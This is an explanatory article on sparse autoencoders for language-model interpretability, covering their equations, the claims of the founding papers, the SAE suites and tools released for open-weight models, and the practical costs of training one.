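# Reproducing sparse autoencoder results on open-weight language models

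## What sparse autoencoders are and what was claimed for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes in the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, and rebuilds that activity using only a few of its own many thousands or millions of units at a time. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each unit will correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a bug in a piece of code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. It drew wide attention in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on their own models. Those models are closed, so outsiders who want to check the results work on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download.

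### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each of many points in its network. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Every layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each coordinate of the activation inside the MLP is called a neuron.

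Interpreting such a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model is doing from knowing that one is active.

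The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more properties of text ("features") than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction in activation space rather than its own coordinate. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features whose directions overlap interfere when they occur together. If each feature is rare, this seldom happens, and the extra features help the model more than the interference hurts it. Each neuron then contributes to many features, so it looks incoherent when viewed alone. Anthropic researchers had already produced superposition in toy networks, but whether it describes real language models is still disputed.

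Forcing a model to be sparse during training does not ensure that each neuron has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons with several meanings. They explain why with an example in which four equally likely contexts, A to D, each determine a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so the neuron with two meanings gives better predictions. They therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training.

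### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation of $d$ numbers. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, one for each latent, and $n$ is normally much larger than $d$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ detects. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. All the decoder directions together are the dictionary, and $n$ is its width. Training minimises

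$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than input dimensions could simply copy its input.

An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser by making its latents' activations tiny and its decoder directions correspondingly long. To prevent this, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) fixes every direction's length at one, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

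The loss has no term for what the latents mean or for what the model does with the activation afterwards. If the latents have sensible meanings and effects on the model's output, that is an empirical result, because training did not directly optimize for either.

Anthropic's papers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for the property that the model supposedly represents. Calling the unit a "latent" avoids assuming that the two match.

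### An example by hand

In this example, activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents. The decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same directions. Every encoder bias is $-0.25$, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and $\lambda$ is $0.5$. The SAE reconstructs the activation $x = (3, 0.2)$.

The encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction and adds the bias:

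- latent 1: $3 - 0.25 = 2.75$
- latent 2: $0.2 - 0.25 = -0.05$, which ReLU sets to 0
- latent 3: $-1.8 - 0.16 - 0.25 = -2.21$, which ReLU sets to 0

The reconstruction is $2.75 \times (1, 0) = (2.75, 0)$. Its squared error is $0.25^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.1025$, the penalty is $0.5 \times 2.75 = 1.375$, and the loss is about 1.48. With all biases at zero, latents 1 and 2 would be active at 3 and 0.2 and would rebuild $x$ exactly, but the penalty would be 1.6, so dropping the small second component gives a lower loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the exact reconstruction has the lower loss (0.32 against 0.38), so the choice of $\lambda$ determines how much detail the autoencoder keeps.

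Latent 1 also has a value of 2.75 where the activation has 3. This is shrinkage, a known defect of the L1 penalty, which grows with the value of every latent and so biases all of them downwards. Templeton and colleagues believed shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

If the features behind latents 1 and 3 are both present at strength 5, then $x = 5(1,0) + 5(-0.6,-0.8) = (2, -4)$. The correct two latents activate, but each has a value of 1.75 instead of 5 because their directions partly cancel. Three directions can share two dimensions with little error only if features whose directions partly cancel rarely occur together.

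### Other ways of enforcing sparsity

Later designs mostly replace the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ and no biases, the SAE above would keep latent 1 at its full value of 3. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens keep more latents than others. If the limit were three latents for the two activations in the example, it would keep one for $(3, 0.2)$ and two for $(2, -4)$. Outside training, it uses a fixed threshold instead of selecting across the batch. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for their latents and pass any value above it through unchanged, which also avoids shrinkage.

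Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested blocks, each larger than the last. Each block must reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the smallest block to represent general concepts and the latents added by larger blocks to represent specific ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution against ranking such designs by reconstruction alone. For instance, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its comparison with JumpReLU on the open model Gemma 2 2B gave mixed results when the researchers looked at how well the model still predicted text.

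### Three measurements

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the example it is 1 for the first activation and 2 for the second, so 1.5 over both. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Gao and colleagues report the fraction being subtracted, under the name of normalised mean squared error. An SAE does well on these two measures if it explains much of the variance at a low L0. That is still no guarantee of anything interesting, and Gao and colleagues give the limiting case: an infinitely wide SAE with one latent for every possible activation would rebuild everything perfectly at an L0 of 1 and reveal no structure at all.

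The autointerp score is meant to measure how well a latent's meaning can be described. Cunningham and colleagues adopted the procedure from OpenAI researchers. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description, then uses only that description to predict the latent's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, one labelled as the number 5 (and, more weakly, personal names) scored 0.57, and one labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

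A description can earn a high score even when it is far too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because the original procedure rewards a description for catching the cases where the latent is active and barely penalizes it for including cases where the latent is inactive. The problem gets worse as latents become narrower.

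### The claims

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, condense Anthropic's programme into two claims: SAEs produce interpretable features, and these features can steer models. Two further claims run through the founding papers, a comparison with neurons and a statement about size. Put so that a test could go against them, the four are:

1. A description based on some of the text that activates a latent predicts the latent's activity on other text.
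2. Under the same scoring procedure, latents do better than the model's neurons.
3. Raising or lowering a latent's activation while the model runs changes the output in the way the description suggests.
4. All this still holds as models and dictionaries grow.

| Work | Model | Activations | Latents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | MLP | 512 to 131,072, with 4,096 studied closely | Blinded ratings, autointerp, pinned latents |
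| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both open-weight | Mainly residual stream | Twice the stream's dimensions in the scoring test | Autointerp against four baselines, patching |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Automated ratings, steering, scaling laws |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Residual stream, late layer | Up to 16 million | Scaling laws, probes, tests of simple explanations |

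Bricken and colleagues made the most careful case for interpretability, using the smallest model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their transformer's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. They chose that latent because it was easy to check. To judge typical latents, they had a blinded rater score 412 stretches of the activation range, from weak to strong, across 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The rater was a co-author, and the sample was small because the work is slow.

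The researchers also asked whether the latents reflect the model or merely its training text. They shuffled the transformer's weights at random and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

Templeton and colleagues had the larger Claude 3 Opus grade how well passages matched the descriptions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. For four latents chosen for their simple meanings, passages that activated a latent strongly matched its description well, and passages that activated it weakly matched less well. They could not rigorously measure at scale whether a latent is active whenever its concept appears. Their results therefore best support the claim that a strongly active latent is a good sign of its concept, while an inactive latent is much weaker evidence that the concept is missing.

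All of Anthropic's evidence favored latents over neurons. Bricken and colleagues had a language model use the descriptions to guess which tokens a unit makes more likely. Its guesses were 74% accurate for latents and 58% accurate for neurons, with 50% expected by chance. In Claude 3 Sonnet, 100 random latents also scored better than 100 random neurons, and 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE was not just recovering existing neurons.

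In the only one of the four studies to use open-weight models, Cunningham and colleagues ran a harder test on the Pythia models. They compared latents with the stream's own coordinates, with random directions, and with two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, using 150 units from each. The latents scored far higher in early layers, but by layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement. SAEs may work less well there, or late units may be harder to describe from the text that activates them.

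The most striking demonstrations came from steering, which means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model processes text. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held a latent for errors in code at three times its highest observed activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they held it at minus five times that activation, the model responded to a faulty program with the output it would have produced without the bug. The best-known case used a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Several of these settings are far outside the range the model reaches on its own, so they are direct evidence of how the latent's direction can change the output, but only indirect evidence of what it does in ordinary use. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise insist that an edit that works need not reveal the computation the unedited model performs.

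Templeton and colleagues also did not test systematically whether steering needs an SAE. In a few case studies, they steered with the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples. This mostly failed where steering with the latent had worked, but they had only a handful of examples to average and claimed no general advantage for SAEs. Gao and colleagues left steering to future work. Cunningham and colleagues ran a more modest experiment, in which they copied latent values from one sentence into another to change the model's answer about who received an object. This took fewer and smaller edits with their SAEs than with principal component analysis.

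SAEs scale in the sense that training loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, as both Anthropic and OpenAI found. Gao and colleagues also report that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error. In Anthropic's largest SAE, 65% of latents were dead, meaning they were never active on 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents. OpenAI's training recipe reduced the proportion to 7%. But the loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, which Templeton and colleagues concede are proxies for interpretability, with no ground truth to check against.

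### What the authors said was missing

Every SAE leaves out part of the activation, and how serious the loss looks depends on how it is measured. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to its predictions. An SAE with 131,072 latents raised this to 94.5%. They advised caution with such figures, and OpenAI's result supports that advice. The same kind of calculation gives 98.2% for the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE, because the baseline, a model with its residual stream wiped, predicts so badly that almost any reconstruction would beat it. By another measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

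SAEs also lack latents for some concepts that the model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept has its own latent depends closely on how often it occurs in the training text. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion working latents. They thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more compute than training the model had.

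It is also unclear what a full set of features would be. When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents, one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three, and it split further in wider dictionaries. They accepted that there may be no correct number of features. Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the latent activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

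### What counts as a replication

"Reproducing" a sparse autoencoder (SAE) result can mean three things, each of which tests something different. Rerunning an analysis on the same SAE, perhaps with latents drawn at random instead of picked by hand, checks the analysis. Training a new SAE on the same model checks whether the latents reflect the model or are specific to one SAE training run. Testing the same claim on a different model checks how general the claim is.

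The tests outsiders can run depend on what each team released. Cunningham and colleagues used public models and published their code, so all three tests are possible. OpenAI released complete SAEs for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer, which shows what activates a latent but doesn't let readers change the latent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the only test outsiders can run is the one on a different model.

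That test assumes what interpretability researchers call universality, the idea that different models come to represent the same features. In the strong form, all models converge on the same basic units. Ronge and colleagues, who test Anthropic's claims on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, adopt the weak form, in which models develop similar features to the extent that they share tasks, data and architecture. The original evidence for either form is thin. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer transformer from different random starting points and matched each latent from one with its closest counterpart from the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, since the copies had the same architecture and data. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on different data,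 and their architectures are not known to be the same.

The earliest test on a different model appeared alongside the 2023 paper. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an SAE on an open one-layer model with a different activation function. He reported that the core results seemed to replicate, since a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. But more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret.

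A successful reproduction of this kind makes the original claim more credible but doesn't confirm it for the original model. A failed one is harder to interpret. The claim may have been too strong, the models may differ, or the open SAE may be worse than Anthropic's because it is narrower or was trained on less data.

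## The sparse autoencoders released for open-weight models

Testing SAE claims on an open model requires an SAE for that model, and training a full set takes a lot of compute. Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much compute to produce its first suite as training GPT-3 took (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., *Gemma Scope*, 2024). Few university groups could pay for that, so the practical starting point is an SAE that a company or larger laboratory has already released. What outsiders can test then depends on which models and layers the released SAEs cover, how many latents they have and whether the training text is public.

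### Six suites compared

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in December 2025. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in October 2024. The interpretability company Goodfire released one SAE each for two Llama models in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen-Scope for its own models in May 2026, and researchers from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology announced Qwen3-Instruct SAE, also for Qwen models, in June.

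In the table, R stands for the residual stream after a layer, M for the output of the MLP, and A for the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. T stands for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the MLP's output from its input. "Tuned" means instruction-tuned, and the number in a model's name is its parameter count (B for billions).

| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE | SAE type | Training text | Code |
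|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B base; 9B tuned | 2B and 9B base: all layers, R, A, M (2B also T); 27B and tuned 9B: three layers, R | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | Google's own | Tutorial; training code not public |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B base | All layers, R, A, M, T | 32K, 128K | Modified TopK | SlimPajama (public) | Training library public |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, tuned | Layer 19 of the 8B, layer 50 of the 70B | Not given in the announcement | Based on an Anthropic recipe of April 2024 | LMSYS-Chat-1M (public) | Example notebooks |
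| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B, base and tuned | All layers, R, A, M, T | 16K and 262K; up to 1M at four layers | JumpReLU, Matryoshka loss | Google's own; public prompts for the tuned models | Tutorial |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B and Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 35B-A3B, base; Qwen3.5 27B tuned | All layers, R | 32K to 128K | TopK | Alibaba's own | None announced |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B, tuned | 1.7B and 4B: all layers, R, A, M; 8B: layers 0 to 8, R | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu (public) | Promised |

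The same letter can cover slightly different measurements. Google DeepMind reads attention before its final linear step, while the Qwen3-Instruct team reads it after that step, so the two groups' attention SAEs are not directly comparable.

The Gemma suites offer the widest choice of settings. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and more than 2,000 counting versions with different L0s. For layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B, the team released a dictionary at every doubling of width from 16K to 1M latents. Researchers can use these, without training their own SAEs, to examine how latents split in wider dictionaries, as Bricken and colleagues saw with base64. Coverage of tuned models is limited to three layers of the 9B, which restricts attempts to repeat Anthropic's steering demonstrations, because those used an assistant rather than a base model.

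In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for the base and tuned versions of all five Gemma 3 sizes. They also trained one combination of width and L0 with several seeds at four depths in each model, so outsiders can compare training runs without doing their own. The suite includes crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of four layers together, and cross-layer transcoders, which do the same for the outputs of all the MLPs and are available for the two smallest Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262K latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most work on a model's behaviour, and transcoders for tracing circuits. It also says the team no longer prioritises fundamental research on SAEs.

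The SAEs for the tuned Gemma 3 models started as copies of those for the base models. McDougall and colleagues then trained the copies further on responses that the tuned models gave to prompts from two public chat datasets. Starting from copies makes it easy to compare a latent before and after instruction tuning. But a similarity between the two versions of a latent is weak evidence that the base and tuned models share a feature, since one version began as a copy of the other.

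Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. They cover only the base model, although the OpenMOSS team examined how well they generalize to fine-tuned models and longer texts.

Goodfire's two SAEs cover one layer each, but one of them is for a 70B model, larger than any in the other five suites. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives an L0 of 91 for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. Goodfire trained both SAEs on chat conversations rather than general web text, and removed latents that it judged harmful. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, also by Goodfire, says that about 30% of the 8B SAE's latents and 3.5% of the 70B's were removed, including dead ones. Failing to find a crime-related latent in these moderated versions is therefore little evidence about Llama, since Goodfire may have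 removed it. Safety researchers could ask for the full versions.

Qwen-Scope is the only one of the six to include mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. The "A3B" in their names means that about 3 billion parameters are used for each token. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) counts 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models, for a total of 544 SAEs with one per layer in each group. For the dense models (those without experts), the two groups differ only in whether TopK keeps 50 or 100 latents. For the mixture-of-experts models they also differ in width, with 50 latents kept in the 32K dictionaries and 100 in the 128K dictionaries. A user who finds that the wider dictionary works better therefore can't tell whether the reason is its width or its L0.

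All but one of the Qwen-Scope models are base models. Working at the same time as the Qwen team, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose tuned models for *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* because these are closer to what people use in practice. However, they trained on educational web pages rather than conversations, so the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs may have fewer latents specific to chat. Their tests also don't fully support the paper's title. They measured reconstruction and ran one steering experiment on refusals, but left automated labelling of latents to future work. At publication, they promised to release the code and weights "in the coming months".

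The widest dictionaries in the table have about 1 million latents, which is only the size of the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding no latent for an obscure concept is therefore weak evidence that an open model lacks the concept.

### Reasoning models and newer releases

The largest open model with public SAEs appears to be DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduces two SAEs for it, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire describes them as the first SAEs for a true reasoning model.

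Few independent researchers can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, so Goodfire supplies databases of the passages that most strongly activate each latent on its download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. Researchers can use these to check whether a latent's description fits those passages, but not to steer the model or see whether the latent is also active on unrelated text. For most people, the R1 SAEs are therefore about as testable as OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, which has only a viewer. *Paper of the Day*, a set of personal reading notes, reports that Goodfire also released the training datasets.

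Studying a distillation, a smaller model trained to imitate R1, takes less compute than studying R1 itself. OpenMOSS released SAEs for an 8B Llama distillation under the name Llama Scope R1, and EleutherAI released one for a 1.5B Qwen distillation. Applying results from these models to R1 assumes that learning to imitate its outputs also reproduces its internal features.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has SAEs from two sources, Goodfire and the interpretability researcher Andy Arditi. Goodfire's model list on Hugging Face includes its hackathon SAE for layer 15, dated August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-20b* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, Arditi released BatchTopK SAEs for the residual stream in September 2025, each with 131K latents.

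Individual researchers have also released SAEs for newer model families. By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 7B version of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, and one by Bartosz Cywinski for the 32B version of Olmo 3. These releases are narrower than the big suites.

Transcoders have also been released for open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set that Hanna and colleagues made for Qwen3, in which each transcoder has 163,840 latents. Hansen points to another set for the Qwen3 family, the cross-layer transcoders from the company BluelightAI.

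### What each degree of openness allows

The least open form of release is a website or API that runs the SAE on someone else's computers. Users can explore latents and sometimes steer the model with them, but only while the owner keeps the service running. Goodfire first offered its Llama SAEs this way and had deprecated both the API and the demonstration by February 2026. It had also published the SAE weights, so outsiders can still repeat much of the work, though not necessarily with the API's steering tools.

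With the weights of both the SAE and the model, researchers can rerun an analysis and change it. They can test a latent's label on new text, or compare steering with the latent against steering with a random direction. They need permission to use both sets of weights, and the licences can differ. The Gemma Scope SAEs have a permissive Creative Commons licence, for instance, while the Gemma 2 models have one written by Google. Some downloads have no standard licence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), for example, used two such sets of cross-layer transcoders with the permission of the person who made them.

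Retraining an SAE also requires the training text and either the code or a full description of the procedure. Neel Nanda, who runs the team behind Gemma Scope, said in a public comment that he does not think its SAEs count as "true open source", because the team could not release the text and did not go to the effort of releasing the code. He considers Gemma 2 itself about as open as Llama.

Several questions about an SAE are hard to answer without the text it was trained on. If Gemma Scope has no latent for some concept, the concept may have been rare in that text, the dictionary may have been too narrow, or the model may not represent the concept in a way that an SAE can find. Someone with the text could at least count how often the concept occurs. Lieberum and colleagues say only that the text for the base models' SAEs came from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. An outsider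 who wants to train a second SAE for comparison, on the same model or on a randomised copy, must use other text, so any difference between the two SAEs could come from the text.

Goodfire's chat-trained SAE shows that the training text can affect what an SAE learns. Goodfire found many latents for formatting tokens and for phrases that recur in chat data, such as the statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date. It also found latents for biomedicine, physics and programming, and was surprised by this breadth in an SAE trained only on chats. Training on different text therefore probably changes part of the dictionary and leaves much of it recognisable, though one SAE can't establish how much.

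Llama Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs avoid this problem because SlimPajama and FineWeb-Edu are public. He and colleagues name the 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu that they used, a tenth of which they kept for evaluation. Qwen-Scope has the same limitation as the Gemma suites, since the Qwen team sampled from in-house pretraining data. Gemma Scope 2's base SAEs depend on Google's text, but an outsider could start from them and approximately repeat the extra training for the tuned models, because the prompts are public and anyone can run the tuned models to generate responses.

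Google DeepMind could in principle have released the recorded activations instead of the text, but the activations filled about 20 pebibytes, or more than 20 million gigabytes. Even with the text and the code, outsiders could not expect to recover exactly the same SAE. Google's training runs for the same layer drew activations from a shared server, and a run that crashed or fell behind could receive different data, or the same data in another order. Researchers can realistically aim to train an SAE with the same recipe and compare its latents with the originals.

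*Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs*, a smaller release, is almost fully open. It trains TopK SAEs on the residual stream of an Olmo 3 reasoning model, using text from two public datasets, and includes the code for collecting activations and training the SAEs.

Openly released SAEs may not stay available. The hobby project Nanda commented on, which replicated SAE work on Llama 3.2 3B, had published its code, data and trained models, but a later reader asked why it was no longer online.

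### The shared software

Neuronpedia lets people look at latents without installing anything. Each latent has a page that shows the passages that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it promotes, how often it is active and, usually, a label written by a language model. Visitors can test the latent on their own text, steer some of the models, or search more than 50 million latents and other directions. The site also hosts results from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs.

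Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, whose supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. The project is still active, and in August 2026 its team announced a new engine for running interpretability experiments. Several of its latest featured releases use methods other than SAEs.

The published labels for SAE latents are hypotheses, and some are wrong in systematic ways. Hansen found a large group of latents in GPT-2 small SAEs that respond to the previous token, and the descriptions written by a language model were wrong for most of them. A replication that picks latents by searching labels will inherit such errors.

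SAELens is a Python library for training SAEs and loading other people's. Teams store their weights in different formats, but SAELens can load many of them with the same command, which takes the names of the release and the SAE. The download page for one of the Gemma Scope 2 models, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, includes instructions for loading it with SAELens. Joseph Bloom, who also trained some of the first public SAEs for GPT-2 small, started the library, and Chanin later became a maintainer.

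SAELens remains in use. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) used version 6.51.1 to train BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and also evaluated Gemma Scope's SAEs for that layer. The paper's own SAEs were trained on about 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's were trained on at least 4 billion. Shared software makes such comparisons easy to run, but it doesn't ensure that the SAEs are equally well trained.

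Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller wrote dictionary_learning, a smaller library that researchers use mainly to train SAEs of different designs under the same conditions. EleutherAI maintains two tools, Sparsify and Delphi. Sparsify trains TopK SAEs and transcoders, and computes the model's activations during training so that users don't need to store them. Delphi automatically labels latents and scores the labels. EleutherAI has also released SAEs for several Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B. Its most recent dated entries in dlouapre's Hugging Face collection, *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability*, are the SAE and transcoder for the 1.5B R1 distillation, from January 2025.

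OpenMOSS maintains Language-Model-SAEs, the library behind Llama Scope. It covers the whole process, from recording activations to training SAEs and browsing the latents, and now also supports crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. The team was still reporting new research with it in September 2025. The library includes a script for replicating a Llama Scope SAE, and the SlimPajama text is public, so Llama Scope should be the easiest large suite to retrain. But the developers warned in their documentation that the examples were out of date and that some methods for splitting work across processors had stopped working, so anyone who tries may first have to repair the code.

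## Training a sparse autoencoder on an open model

Researchers must train their own SAE if nobody has released the one they need, or if they want to replicate a released one. The network is simple, and one GPU can train it overnight. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which activations to record, how to rescale them and how to evaluate the result. Groups that make these choices differently can get different SAEs and different scores from the same model.

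### From text to activations

The first step is to choose a model, layer and site. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of its 26 layers. Gao and colleagues chose later layers, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

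A layer number alone does not identify where in the model the activations are read. One run in *Jbloom's workspace*, the log of Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 small experiments, uses the residual stream before layer 3, while Han (2024), in *Llama-3-8B SAEs (layer 25, Post-MLP Residual Stream)*, uses it after the layer. Software can also number layers differently. According to the download page for *Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs*, its layer $L$ is entry $L+1$ in the list of activations that Hugging Face's library returns. An SAE still runs on activations from the neighbouring layer, so nothing alerts the user to the mistake.

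The researcher then runs text through the model and records an activation for each token. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so training on them in order would give unrepresentative batches. Bloom, like many others, uses a buffer to avoid this. His code fills it with the activations of about 500,000 tokens, shuffles them, trains on half and refills the buffer.

Passage length limits what an SAE can learn. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens and Korznikov and colleagues on 512, while the Olmo SAEs were trained on up to 8,192. Training on 64-token passages includes no activations that depend on something 100 tokens back. Subject matter also affects what an SAE learns. *Making an LLM interpretability playground*, an account of a home project on a Qwen model, reports completions that were formal and educational even when a latent's label suggested neither. For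 the next run, the author planned to replace the educational web pages in the training text with general ones.

Before training, many groups filter out unusual activations and rescale the rest. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of an activation's coordinates from each coordinate, then scale the result to length one. The activation $(4, 1, 1)$ becomes $(2, -1, -1)$ and then about $(0.82, -0.41, -0.41)$. The activation $(8, 2, 2)$ becomes the same vector, so the SAE's input doesn't contain the original activation's length.

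### Width, sparsity and cost

Korznikov and colleagues gave their Gemma SAEs 32 latents for each of the activation's 2,304 dimensions, or 73,728 in all. The encoder and the decoder each need one weight for every pairing of a dimension with a latent:

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 73{,}728 \approx 340 \text{ million weights}$$

They trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. At two bytes per number, storing all the activations would take

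$$500{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.3 \text{ terabytes}$$

Most groups stream activations because a buffer of 500,000 tokens needs only about 2.3 gigabytes, compared with about 2.3 terabytes to store activations for 500 million tokens. But with streaming, the language model has to process the text again for every new training run.

The SAE itself fits easily on one GPU. At four bytes each, its weights take about 1.4 gigabytes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, for a total of about 5.4 gigabytes. Korznikov and colleagues used a variant of Adam with a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 4,098 activations, which works out to about 122,000 steps. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

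One SAE is rarely enough, because nobody knows the right sparsity in advance. Korznikov and colleagues tried five values of L0, from 80 to 320. At 12 GPU-hours per SAE, a sweep of that size takes 60 GPU-hours for one SAE design at one layer, not counting repeats with other seeds.

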